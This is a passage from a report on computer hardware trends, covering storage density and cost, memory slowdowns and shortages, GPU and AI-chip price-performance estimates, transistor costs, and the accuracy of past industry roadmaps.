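The first three growth rates are calculated from the densities in the table, and the 740 gigabits in the last row from IBM's growth rate and final figure. For a few years around 2000, density doubled every year. Plumer and colleagues attribute some of the gain to more sensitive reading sensors, but more of it to better writing heads and especially better coatings. Perpendicular magnetization then kept growth above 40 percent until about 2010. Kryder expected rapid growth to continue to 2020, but it slowed abruptly.

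Density could not have kept growing at 40 percent a year for long anyway. At that rate, it would have gone from 520 gigabits in 2010 to 10 terabits by 2019, which is roughly the figure Thiele gave as the ultimate limit of magnetic storage. Thiele thought that reaching this limit would take both HAMR and platters on which the manufacturer shapes every bit individually.

### IBM's figures for 2012 to 2025

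The best recent data on storage come from IBM, which sells tape systems. Lauhoff and Shahidi (2026) presented them in *Data Storage Trends* at a Library of Congress meeting that March.

| | Flash | Hard disk | Tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density growth per year | 31% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Doubling time of density | 2.6 years | 8.5 years | 4 years |
| Best density in 2025 (gigabits per square inch) | about 18,600 | about 2,130 | 20 |
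| Change in cost per bit per year | −17% | −13% | −14% |
| Halving time of cost | 3.7 years | 5 years | 4.6 years |
| Cost per terabyte in 2025 | about $70 | $15 | $2 |
| Capacity shipped (million terabytes) | about 1,000 | about 1,645 | 177 (2024) |

For a price that falls by a fraction d each year, the halving time is

halving time = ln 2 / −ln(1 − d)

For disks, d is 0.13, so the price halved every 0.693 / 0.139 = 5.0 years. A terabyte of disk therefore cost about a sixth as much in 2025 as in 2012.

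The density figures are for the densest product on sale each year. For flash and disks, "cost" is the industry's revenue divided by the bits it shipped, so it includes profit and rises in a shortage even if production costs fall. The tape figure is the price of a cartridge of compressed data, excluding the drive. The slides are not fully consistent. One chart shows disk density growing about 11 percent a year, and another lists the cost of a terabyte of flash as $66.

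Disk storage became cheaper per bit partly because density rose and partly because each square inch of platter became cheaper. Density growth of 8.5 percent a year would alone have cut the cost per bit by 8 percent a year, but the cost fell by 13 percent, so each square inch became about 6 percent cheaper a year. In flash, density growth alone would have cut the cost per bit by 24 percent a year, but the cost fell by only 17 percent, so each square inch of chip became about 9 percent more expensive a year. These estimates are rough because they compare the best products with average prices, but the increase for flash fits the way manufacturers now make it, by adding layers that each need extra processing.

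In 2025, flash cost four to five times as much per terabyte as disk. If both prices kept falling at the rates in the table, flash would take more than 30 years to match the price of disk.

Tape density can still grow a lot, because a bit on the densest tape in the table takes up about 32,000 square nanometres, over 100 times as much as a bit on a disk. For this reason, Fontana, Decad and Hetzler (2012) predicted in *Technology Roadmap Comparisons for TAPE, HDD, and NAND Flash* that tape density would grow faster than that of disks and flash. They were right about disks but wrong about flash, because flash makers stacked cells. Lantz (2024) presented an IBM laboratory demonstration at 317 gigabits per square inch, 16 times the density of the product in the table. If density grew 19 percent a year, products would take 16 years to reach that level. David Rosenthal (2025) considers such a delay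 normal in the blog post *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead*, citing IBM charts in which a tape density demonstrated by researchers in 2006 reached the market in 2022.

IBM's previous edition, *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2025), gave a higher rate for tape, 26 percent a year, but its last data point was a denser IBM cartridge outside the common LTO format. The newer data end with an LTO cartridge, so the drop to 19 percent probably reflects the change of product more than a slowdown.

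### Floods, mergers and extra platters

In October 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed several disk factories, and disk prices rose for the first time in decades. Muehlhauser and Rieber found in 2014 that the cost per gigabyte had been comparatively flat since then. They concluded that the floods had slowed the fall in prices, at least temporarily, whereas physical limits had stopped CPU clock speeds from rising.

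The floods caused the 2011 jump in prices, but the trilemma explains most of the slower decline that followed. Density growth had already slowed in about 2010, and damage to factories does not change how many bits fit on a square inch. Prices resumed their fall after the floods, but at a lower rate that lasted until 2025, long after manufacturers had rebuilt.

Market structure probably contributed too. Tom's Hardware's *High-capacity HDD roadmap* reports that more than 220 companies have made hard disks since 1956, and that only Seagate, Toshiba and Western Digital are left in 2026. Three sellers have less reason to cut prices than a dozen would. Flash also took over much of the market for disks. IRDS's *Mass Data Storage* (2023), part of the semiconductor industry's roadmap, reports that more than 95 percent of new laptops had flash drives by 2023. The research firm TRENDFOCUS argues that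 the shrinking consumer market led disk makers to cut development budgets and staff and to concentrate on fewer, less risky projects. But companies also have to spend more on research as the physics gets harder, so it is difficult to separate the effects of smaller budgets from those of harder physics. Disk makers would have needed HAMR even with larger budgets, though low budgets may have delayed it.

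Manufacturers partly made up for slow growth in density by putting more platters in each drive. Western Digital's 40-terabyte drive of 2026 has 11, and the company plans drives with 14. Going from 11 to 14 adds 27 percent to a drive's capacity, equal to about three years of density growth at 8.5 percent. The cost per bit falls by much less, because the extra platters and heads cost money and only the cost of the case, motor and electronics is spread over more data. Manufacturers also cannot keep adding platters for long, because the drive's height is fixed.

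### Whether HAMR has restored growth

Seagate first shipped HAMR drives commercially in early 2024 and has shipped them in quantity since early 2025. By 2026 it was supplying two large cloud companies with 44-terabyte models. Toshiba and Western Digital still sell drives based on other methods and plan to move to HAMR gradually. The largest models from all three companies reach their full capacity with shingled recording, in which tracks overlap like roof tiles. The overlap fits more data on each disk but makes changing that data slow.

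IBM's two editions show the first sign of a recovery. The densest disk on sale stored about 1,800 gigabits per square inch in 2024 and 2,130 in 2025. This 18 percent increase is twice the average annual rate since 2012, but it covers only one year and the figures are rounded.

Manufacturers expect drive capacity to keep growing slowly. Seagate plans drives of 50 terabytes for 2028, 60 for 2029 or 2030, and more than 80 for 2031. Growth from 44 to 80 terabytes in five years is 13 percent a year. Western Digital's target of about 100 terabytes by 2029 or 2030 implies faster growth, but part of it would come from extra platters. These rates are all well below the 40 percent a year that was normal for half a century.

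Rosenthal doubts even these plans. In the 2025 post, Rosenthal expected HAMR to accelerate density growth "somewhat", because new technologies tend to improve quickly at first and more slowly as they age. In *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026*, Rosenthal (2026) conceded that the acceleration could be significant. But Seagate had needed more than 25 years to bring HAMR to market, and Rosenthal warned that the next steps might also take longer than the company projected.

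Seagate's missed forecasts support that caution. From about 2016, the company repeatedly announced high-volume production for the following year, but the light-focusing elements wore out, the platters degraded under repeated heating and too many parts failed in production. The 2023 edition of the industry roadmap reported that Seagate expected 50-terabyte drives in 2026, but the company now plans to send customers the first samples in late 2027.

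Laboratory results show that disk capacity can still grow. Seagate's slides for the 2026 meeting chart HAMR demonstrations on a scale that runs to 7 terabytes per platter, about twice what each platter of Western Digital's 40-terabyte drive holds. Fourteen 7-terabyte platters would make a 98-terabyte drive. But Rosenthal notes that the density of disks on sale in 2025 was first reached in a laboratory in 2012. A similar delay would put a 98-terabyte drive on sale in the late 2030s.

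The obstacles beyond that are familiar from the trilemma. At 10 gigabits per square inch, a bit measured 803 by 80 nanometres. At 3 terabits it would measure 21 by 10, and the sensor would have to be 13.5 nanometres wide. Seagate lists three problems at this scale:

- The head has to fly even lower, which requires smoother platters and a thinner film of lubricant.
- Very small grains lose some of their magnetization and anisotropy, and they vary more in the temperature at which the head can write to them.
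- Manufacturers can hardly print such small sensors, and thermal noise increases as the sensing layer shrinks.

HAMR has therefore partly reversed the slowdown. Growth of 10 to 20 percent a year is plausible for the rest of the decade, but a return to the faster growth of Kryder's law is implausible.

### Flash: stacking instead of shrinking

A flash cell is a transistor with an extra layer that traps electrons behind an insulator. A high voltage forces electrons through the insulator, and the trapped charge changes the voltage at which the transistor turns on. The chip reads the bit by testing that voltage. Each cycle of writing and erasing damages the insulator a little, so the cell eventually wears out and leaks charge.

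For years, manufacturers made flash cheaper by shrinking its cells, as they did with transistors in CPUs. Shrinking stopped at feature sizes of about 15 nanometres, because the cells held so few electrons that data faded too soon, and because neighbouring cells disturbed each other. According to the industry roadmap, development of flat flash has ended.

Manufacturers turned to stacking memory cells. They deposit many layers of material, etch deep, narrow holes through them and form a cell wherever a hole crosses a layer. The first such chips had 24 to 36 layers. Many engineers expected a limit near 100 because the holes would become too deep to etch, but in 2015 the memory maker SK Hynix showed how to build one complete stack on top of another. By 2023, chips with 232 layers were on sale, and the industry was discussing 1,000.

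Stacked cells are also larger than the last flat ones and hold more electrons, so manufacturers can store more bits in each. A cell that stores b bits must distinguish 2^b levels of charge, so four bits need 16 levels and five need 32. Going from four bits to five therefore raises capacity by only 25 percent but halves the distance between levels. Cells with more bits also survive fewer write cycles. Most flash in 2023 stored three bits per cell.

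The 31 percent annual growth in density comes from a change in method. The count of bits per square inch of chip includes every layer, so it can keep growing with more layers while each cell stays the same size.

Stacking also has limits, because every layer adds manufacturing time and cost, whereas a successful shrink used to make all cells cheaper at once. In IBM's figures, density rose only 3 percent between 2024 and 2025, from about 18,000 to 18,600 gigabits per square inch. This may be a pause between product generations, but it has already lowered the average annual growth rate since 2012 from 34 to 31 percent.

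### Memory chips

DRAM slowed down in stages. Muehlhauser and Rieber quote the history from Hennessy and Patterson's textbook, which gives the first three rates in this table:

| Period | Growth in capacity | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years to 1998 | Fourfold every three years | 59% |
| 1998–2006 | Twofold every two years | 41% |
| 2006–2010 | Twofold in four years | 19% |
| Recent years | About twofold per decade | 7% |

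The first three rows give the capacity of one chip and the last gives bits per area, but the trend is clear. A DRAM cell stores its bit as charge on a capacitor. The charge leaks away within a fraction of a second, so the chip must read and rewrite every cell many times a second. If the capacitor is too small, the chip cannot distinguish a 1 from a 0. Manufacturers have kept the capacitor large enough by making it taller as its base shrinks, and it is now so tall and thin that further shrinking is very difficult.

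Progress in SRAM has also slowed. Its price fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly afterwards, and its density almost stopped improving in recent process nodes. TSMC and Intel now claim about 38 megabits per square millimetre for their latest processes, which is just under 20 percent more than before and took unusually long to achieve. If SRAM cells hardly shrink, a CPU designer who wants to double a cache has to give it nearly twice the area.

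Manufacturers already stack DRAM, but differently from flash. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data to AI accelerators, consists of several finished DRAM chips stacked and connected vertically. This puts more memory close to the processor and speeds up the flow of data, but it does not make bits cheaper, because the factory has to produce every chip in the stack separately. HBM is expensive. The market researcher TrendForce expects the HBM4 generation to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit ($24 to $44 per gigabyte) in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

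3D DRAM would increase memory density the way stacking did for flash, by forming many layers of cells in one piece of silicon. Each process step would create cells in many layers at once. Manufacturers first have to redesign the cell, because a tall capacitor does not fit into a thin layer. The industry's plans have become firmer since 2021. If they succeed, density could again grow much faster than 7 percent a year, but until then DRAM remains close to a plateau.

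### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

After a long decline, storage prices began to rise in late 2025. AI companies store enormous amounts of training data, saved copies of models and model outputs. In September 2025, buyers of large disk drives faced waits of more than a year, and Western Digital raised the price of all its drives, according to Tom's Hardware's *Expect HDD, SSD shortages as AI rewrites the rules of storage hierarchy* (2025). Disk makers had reportedly added little manufacturing capacity in a decade. Demand for tape also rose, and manufacturers shipped 57 percent more LTO tape capacity in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to TechSpot's *Magnetic tape storage is booming again*.

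Memory prices rose the most. According to figures from the research firm Counterpoint, reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $200 billion, 369 percent higher than a year before, while shipments were only about 4 percent higher. These figures imply that the average price rose by a factor of about 4.5 (4.69 / 1.04). At the rate flash prices fell after 2012, a 4.5-fold reduction takes eight years.

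TrendForce expected contract prices to rise by another 10 to 15 percent for ordinary DRAM and 15 to 20 percent for flash in the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). Its forecasts for 2027 add up to a further rise of 8 to 31 percent for DRAM, mostly in the first half. Industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two to three quarters as manufacturers continue to restrict shipments, according to Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026).

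Cloud companies are paying these prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will take 47 percent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. Since their total capital spending should grow by half in 2027, their spending on DRAM and flash would more than double.

A price rise of this kind is not evidence of a technical limit. Technology determines what it costs to make a bit, but in a shortage the price depends on how much the most eager buyers will pay for a fixed supply. A technical limit stops production costs from falling but doesn't raise them for existing chips. Prices also rose for DDR4, an older type of DRAM whose technology had not changed (Han, 2026, *Enterprise SSD shortage lifts DDR4 8Gb 3Q26 contract prices*). Disks became more expensive in the same year that their density grew unusually fast.

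The surge in demand caused the price rise, but the slowdown in DRAM progress helps to explain why supply could not respond quickly. When DRAM capacity grew by 59 percent a year, a manufacturer could raise its output considerably by updating the machines in an existing factory. At 7 percent a year, almost all extra supply has to come from new factories, which take years to build. High memory prices also make it more expensive for AI companies to keep increasing training compute.

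### How storage compares with CPUs

| Quantity | Growth per year at its fastest | Recent growth per year | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU clock frequency | almost 40% | under 2% | Nearly stopped |
| Single-thread performance | 52% | 5–10% (PC processors) | Slowed |
| DRAM density | 59% | about 7% | Slowed |
| Disk density | about 100% | 8.5%; 18% in 2025 | Slowed, then partly recovered |
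| Flash density | not stated | 31% | Cells stopped shrinking, but stacking kept density growing |

Progress in CPUs and disks slowed for similar physical reasons. Both depend on an energy barrier, which stops electrons in a transistor and holds a disk's magnetic grains in place. Thermal energy can overcome this barrier, and the error rate rises exponentially as the barrier gets lower, so engineers reached a point where they could not lower it any further.

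Disk makers could get around their limit by briefly heating one tiny spot and leaving the rest of the platter cold, because a magnetic grain has to change direction only when someone writes to it. A CPU's transistors have to switch all the time, so a method that uses extra energy on each switch would make the heat problem worse. Stacking also suits flash better than processors, because nearly all of a flash chip's cells are idle at any moment.

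DRAM cells need regular refreshing, which uses power and produces heat even when no program is reading them, but far less than CPU logic does. This makes stacking more practical for main memory than for CPU cores, so DRAM is more likely than the CPU to leave its plateau.

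## Computing power per dollar: CPUs, GPUs and AI chips

Price-performance, the computing power that a dollar buys, can rise even when no core runs a single program faster. AI companies spread their work over thousands of chips, so price-performance matters more to them than single-thread performance. Published growth rates for GPUs range from about 15 to almost 60 percent a year. Much of this variation comes from how researchers define performance and price.

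### What goes into the ratio

Most studies use peak performance, calculated from a chip's specifications. NVIDIA's Tesla K40m GPU has 960 arithmetic units for 64-bit numbers. Each can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle at 745 MHz, so the peak is 960 × 2 × 745 million, or 1.43 trillion FLOP/s. Real programs rarely reach this peak, because the units often wait for data. NVIDIA's published figures also assume a boosted clock frequency that a chip can hold only for a limited time, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues point out in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026).

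The gap between peak and achieved speed affects the growth rate only if it changes over time. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found little sign that it had changed up to 2017. At the rates it reported, peak speed per dollar would rise tenfold in 10 to 16 years, and scores per dollar on PassMark's GPU benchmark would rise tenfold in 12 years.

The number format matters far more. A computer can store a number in 64, 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits, and shorter numbers are less accurate but need smaller circuits and less memory. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), by Asya Bergal, got three very different answers for GPUs:

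| Operations counted | Time to a tenfold gain | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 17 years | 15% | 5.1 years |
| 16-bit | 10 years | 26% | 3.0 years |
| 16-bit multiply-and-add, including matrix units | 5 years | 58% | 1.5 years |

Bergal suspected that 16-bit arithmetic was partly catching up, as designers gave it more of the chip's area.

Bergal's table uses the prices at which online shops sold GPUs. Using manufacturers' launch prices instead lowers the 32-bit figure from 17 years to 12.5. Large AI chips have no official retail price, since companies negotiate bulk orders. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of their GPUs out of the per-dollar analysis because they had no price for them.

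Nearly all studies count only the purchase price, not electricity, cooling or buildings. Many also adjust for inflation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* makes this adjustment with consumer prices, because nobody publishes a price index for AI equipment. Its figures therefore reflect the price of GPUs relative to consumer goods and services in general.

### Reconciling the older estimates

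The usual long-run estimate for CPUs is that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.3 years. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom calculated it in 2008 from computer prices and scores on LINPACK, a floating-point benchmark. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) gives their result as a tenfold gain every 7.7 years, with a 95 percent interval of 6.5 to 9.2 years. The data go back to the 1940s, so they mostly describe the time before clock rates stalled.

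The pace also varied a great deal within that period, so a single doubling time for all of it is of little use for forecasting. The economist William Nordhaus found that computing power per dollar grew by less than 30 percent a year in the 1960s and 1970s and by around 80 percent a year from 1980 to 2001.

A comparison that Epoch AI published in 2022 lists the CPU figure next to a doubling time of 4.4 years, which is Bergal's figure for 32-bit arithmetic on GPUs. The two figures do not conflict, because they describe different chips in different decades.

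For its 2022 estimate, Epoch AI merged two data sets into a list of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and NVIDIA released between 2006 and 2021. Their 32-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95 percent interval: 2.24 to 2.72), or grew 33 percent a year. Bergal's launch prices give a slower rate, with a doubling time of 3.8 years, partly because Bergal tracked only the best value at each date. When Epoch AI kept only the GPUs with the best value in each month, its doubling time lengthened to 2.95 years.

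GPUs that researchers used for machine learning improved faster, doubling their computing power per dollar every 2.07 years. This estimate is based on only 26 GPUs, and its confidence interval runs from 1.54 to 3.13 years. Epoch AI suspected that the rate was faster because laboratories had begun to buy better GPUs. Epoch AI's follow-up, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found almost the same figures.

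Del Sozzo and colleagues found faster growth among 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025. Performance per dollar, unadjusted for inflation, rose 41 percent a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 31 percent in 32-bit. They counted matrix units together with ordinary arithmetic units, whereas Epoch AI had analysed the two separately, and they ignored less common chips. NVIDIA's GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the 16-bit series uses 32-bit speeds for the older ones. If the switch to 16-bit doubled the speed once, it adds about 4 percent a year over 18 years.

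### Weighting chips by sales

A list of models gives a GPU that hardly anyone bought the same weight as a bestseller. In 2026, Epoch AI avoided this by estimating what buyers got for their money in each quarter from 2023 to 2025:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

Across 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year in constant 2025 dollars (90 percent interval 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years (interval 1.4 to 2.3). Without the inflation adjustment, it grew by 45 percent a year.

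Growth was very uneven. From early 2023 to mid-2024 it was only 6 percent a year, because most of the money went to one chip, NVIDIA's H100, whose price fell slowly. Then NVIDIA's Blackwell generation arrived, and performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year. The table combines Epoch AI's quarterly data on spending and value:

| Quarter | Blackwell's share of spending | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
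|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Spring 2024 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Late 2024 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Spring 2025 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Late 2025 | 79% | 2.32 |

Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40 percent a year. Epoch AI's figure of 49 percent is higher because it comes from a line fitted through all 12 quarters, and a flat start followed by a steep rise makes that line steeper. The data contain only one change of generation, so the 49 percent is a weak guide to the next one. The interval does not reflect that uncertainty because it comes from resampling the same data.

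A longer comparison supports this rate. In 2025 dollars, NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did at launch in 2016, but it has about 200 times the performance. Using unrounded figures, Epoch AI calculates a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar over those nine years, which is also 49 percent a year.

### Operations times bit width

Epoch AI measures a chip's performance by multiplying its operations per second by the number of bits in each operand. Suppose a chip does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The product is 16,000 trillion in both cases, so switching to shorter numbers doesn't raise the chip's measured performance. The US government uses the same measure in its export controls on AI chips.

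Without this correction, growth can look spectacular. "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang, holds that GPUs improve much faster than Moore's law would suggest. In 2024, NVIDIA presented a 1,000-fold gain over eight years, from 19 trillion operations a second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers and the B200 figure for 4-bit numbers. The B200 figure also assumes sparsity, a technique that doubles the peak rate by skipping zeros when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. Multiplying by bit width and leaving out sparsity turns the gain into

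(10,000 × 4) / (19 × 16) = 132

The correction assumes that halving the number of bits doubles the speed, which is not always true. NVIDIA rates the B300, the GPU in GB300 systems, at 14,000 trillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers but only 4,500 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Multiplying each speed by its number of bits gives 56,000 and 36,000 trillion, or 184 and 118 times the P100's figure. Epoch AI's "roughly 200 times" therefore seems to be based on the 4-bit speed. A company that trains its models with 8-bit numbers would get about 21 times as much computing power per dollar as with a P100, an increase of 41 percent a year.

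However, a company whose model learns just as well with shorter numbers gets more for its money, and the bit-width measure doesn't count that gain. The measure is therefore a better guide to hardware progress than to the cost of training a particular model.

### Why Google's and Amazon's chips look cheap

According to the same data, Google's TPU v6e provided 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300 in late 2025, and Amazon's Trainium2 provided 1.9 times as much. Google and Amazon designed these chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI based the chips' prices on what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. NVIDIA's prices, by contrast, include its profit.

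In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, the analyst Bajarin (2026) puts gross margins on GPUs in the mid-70s percent. At a margin of 75 percent, a chip costs its maker a quarter of the selling price. Counted at cost, the GB300 would score 9.3 on the scale in the table, compared with 5.9 for the TPU v6e. This rough calculation suggests that the TPU leads in the table only because the GB300 is counted at its selling price. Google still gets its computing power more cheaply than NVIDIA's customers do, because it pays a smaller margin.

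### How accelerators improved while CPU cores slowed

GPUs can turn extra transistors directly into throughput by adding arithmetic units, whereas Pollack's rule limits what a CPU core gains from them. *KHARMA* (2024), a paper on simulation software for astrophysics, explains that GPU designers also free up space by omitting branch prediction and the circuits that reorder instructions. From 2006 to 2023, peak GPU performance on 64-bit numbers, without matrix units, grew 40 percent a year (2^(0.49t), with t in years), the pace of Moore's law.

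Besides more transistors, higher clock frequencies and larger chips contributed. Sun and colleagues considered higher clock frequencies the most important factor up to 2019. CPUs also gained from parallel arithmetic. By 2019, an Intel server processor with many cores and wide arithmetic units had more than half the peak 32-bit performance of NVIDIA's best GPU.

In AI arithmetic, progress was much faster. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, split up a 5,000-fold gain per chip between 2012 and 2024 in the slides *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024). The last column of this table is a judgement based on the mechanisms:

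| Source of the gain | Factor | Can it recur? |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 | Barely: two more halvings lead to a single bit |
| Matrix and other complex instructions | 12.5 | Mostly not: little overhead remains |
| Finer manufacturing | 3 | Yes, but more slowly |
| Sparsity | 2 | To a limited extent |
| Larger chips | 2 | Yes, at a higher price |

The factor of 32 for number formats lies between two simple estimates. Using an eighth of the bits cuts memory traffic by a factor of 8 and the area of a multiplier by a factor of 64. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law*, which covers an earlier ten-year period, credits formats with a 16-fold gain. As *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) notes, shorter formats reduce accuracy, and a single bit can represent only two values.

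Matrix units save energy by spreading the overhead of each instruction over many multiplications. In the older technology that Dally uses as an example, the overhead of fetching and decoding an instruction and its data is 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while one 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5. A matrix instruction has the same 30 picojoules of overhead and uses 110 on arithmetic. If it does 64 multiplications, as NVIDIA's first matrix units did in each cycle, the total per multiplication falls from 31.5 to 2.2 picojoules. Overhead is then about a fifth of the total, so removing it completely would save little more.

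Number formats, complex instructions and sparsity account for a factor of 800. The remaining factor of 6 is equivalent to 16 percent a year, and about two fifths of that growth came from larger chips, which cost more to make. Dally's split may understate the contribution of manufacturing, because 64-bit performance grew by 40 percent a year without shorter formats or matrix units. But some of that growth came from gains in clock frequency that are hard to repeat. The part of past growth that can continue is therefore probably between 16 and 40 percent a year per chip, and lower per dollar.

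A lithography machine can print at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, which limits the size of a single piece of silicon. NVIDIA therefore built the B200 from two pieces of nearly that size, joined by a very fast connection. Manufacturers can add more pieces, but each one adds to the cost, so larger packages raise performance per chip much more than performance per dollar.

Higher power use has a similar drawback, because price-performance figures leave out the cost of electricity and cooling and so overstate the value of chips that use more power. Dally reports a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency alongside the 5,000-fold gain in speed, which implies that power per chip quadrupled. The fastest NVIDIA GPU used 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025.

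Designers also reassigned silicon that had served other users, which they can do only once with the same silicon. NVIDIA, for example, cut 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientists need, so much that AMD's best GPU of 2025 was 63 times as fast at it as NVIDIA's B300, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

Among NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, memory bandwidth per dollar grew by only 7.8 percent a year, compared with 41 percent for 16-bit arithmetic performance per dollar. For programs that spend most of their time moving data, performance per dollar therefore grew not much faster than the single-thread performance of PC processors.

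Dally expects another tenfold gain in efficiency from better number formats, sparsity and data movement. Even if price-performance improved by the full tenfold, that would sustain growth of 49 percent a year for less than six years. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that past rates will continue, because shorter formats and multi-piece chips may soon bring diminishing returns. Their doubt seems justified, but engineers have found new one-time gains often enough since 2012 that an abrupt stop would be surprising.

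### Are transistors still getting cheaper?

If one-time gains run out, price-performance will depend more on the cost of a transistor. Under Moore's law, that cost once fell with every process node, but the rising cost of factories has put upward pressure on it. According to Rock's law, as described by Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years.

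Bajarin estimates that a factory for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at TSMC's 5-nanometre node and costs $28 billion to $30 billion at the 2-nanometre and A16 nodes. (A wafer is the silicon disc on which manufacturers print chips.) Recovering that money over five years adds about $5,300 to the cost of each 5-nanometre wafer and $9,700 to each of the newer ones. Such estimates are uncertain, and SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Fab Costs* gives $40 billion for the same capacity in Arizona, even though that plan was for older processes.

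More expensive wafers can still yield cheaper transistors if density rises faster than the price:

change in cost per transistor = change in wafer price / change in density

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's wafer pricing now $18,000 for a 3nm wafer* reports that wafer prices more than tripled in ten years. Whether the step from 3 to 2 nanometres raises the cost per transistor depends on which price report is right. TSMC's logic density rises by up to 1.2-fold. The trade website Design & Reuse expects the wafer price to rise from $20,000 to $30,000, which would make each transistor 25 percent more expensive (1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25). TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cites a report of a 10–20 percent increase, which would leave the cost per transistor unchanged or lower it by up to 8 percent.

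Some in the industry think transistors stopped getting cheaper much earlier. Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the chip company MonolithIC 3D, argued in 2014 that the cost per transistor had stopped falling at the 28-nanometre node. Or-Bach reports that Milind Shah of Google agreed in 2023, telling a conference that the cost "remains flat gen over gen". In Bajarin's model, the cost of a billion transistors on a large AI chip rises from about $5.40 at 5 nanometres to about $11 at A16. Bajarin is more confident of the direction than of the exact amount.

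ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, disagrees and expects the number of working transistors per euro to keep rising well into the next decade (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML Investor Day takeaways*). Both ASML and Or-Bach have a commercial interest in their positions, since Or-Bach's company promotes stacked chips as the alternative to shrinking. Part of the disagreement also comes from their different methods. Dividing wafer price by logic density ignores defects, which ruin a larger share of big chips, and on-chip memory, which hardly shrinks any more. When these are included, costs at the newest nodes seem more likely to be flat or rising than falling.

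The cost of transistors matters less for AI chips than the debate suggests. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors. By Bajarin's figures, they would cost about $430 at the 5-nanometre node and $880 at A16, while the chip sold for $26,000 in 2025. Doubling the cost of the transistors would add less than 2 percent to the price. Memory matters more. The B300 has 270 gigabytes, which would cost $6,500 to $12,000 at the price forecast for HBM4 in 2027. A cut in NVIDIA's margin could also raise price-performance substantially without any technical progress.

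Cheaper transistors are therefore no longer the main source of progress in AI chips. Buyers pay for new nodes because each chip does more work and uses less energy per operation. Bajarin argues that AI is the first market rich enough to absorb the higher cost, and that without it the most advanced manufacturing would have slowed much more. Makers of CPUs for cheap computers have thinner margins, so higher transistor costs give them less reason to enlarge their cores. This makes the CPU plateau more likely to last.

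## Past forecasts and roadmaps: how well trends were predicted

People have forecast progress in computer hardware since the 1960s, and enough of their target dates have passed to check their accuracy. Some forecasters extended growth trends past the point where those trends broke, while others announced the end of trends that continued for another decade or more.

### Clock frequencies that never arrived

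For many years the chip industry published the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a shared plan with targets up to 15 years ahead. More than 800 people contributed to the 2001 edition. Andrew Kahng, who chaired its design group, listed its targets for processor clock speeds in *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002): 6.7 GHz in 2007, 11.5 GHz in 2010, 19.3 GHz in 2013 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. IBM's Power 6 of 2007 ran at 4.7 GHz, 30 percent below that year's target. Intel's 6.0 GHz chip came out seven years after the last target date and ran at about a fifth of the 2016 target speed.

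Kurzweil reused these targets as a forecast. Muehlhauser and Rieber point out that a chart of clock speed in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) takes its line for 2001 to 2016 from the roadmap's 2002 edition.

Kahng's group had foreseen part of the problem. It no longer expected frequency to double with every process node, because designers could not make pipeline stages much shorter. But its targets still depended on supply voltage falling from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.4 volts in 2016, and threshold voltage falling to 3 millivolts, while leakage per micrometre of transistor width rose a thousandfold. Supply voltage is still about 0.7 volts, at which each switch takes three times as much energy as at 0.4. The group also calculated that designers would need to improve power management 25-fold by 2016. The roadmap contained many requirements with no known solution, which contributors called "red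 bricks". Its numbers described what the industry would need to achieve, not necessarily what its engineers expected.

Kahng reports in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* that the group lowered its projection of frequency growth twice. It cut the figure from 17 percent a year in the 2001 edition to 8 percent in 2007, when it accepted a limit of 130 watts per chip, and 4 percent was the likely figure for 2013. Actual growth since 2003 has been under 2 percent. Product frequencies were already visibly flattening in 2007, but the group felt that projecting no growth "would stall device and circuit innovation needed by other semiconductor products". Such a roadmap, read as a forecast, is therefore likely to be too high when a growth trend is breaking down.

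### Density forecasts did better

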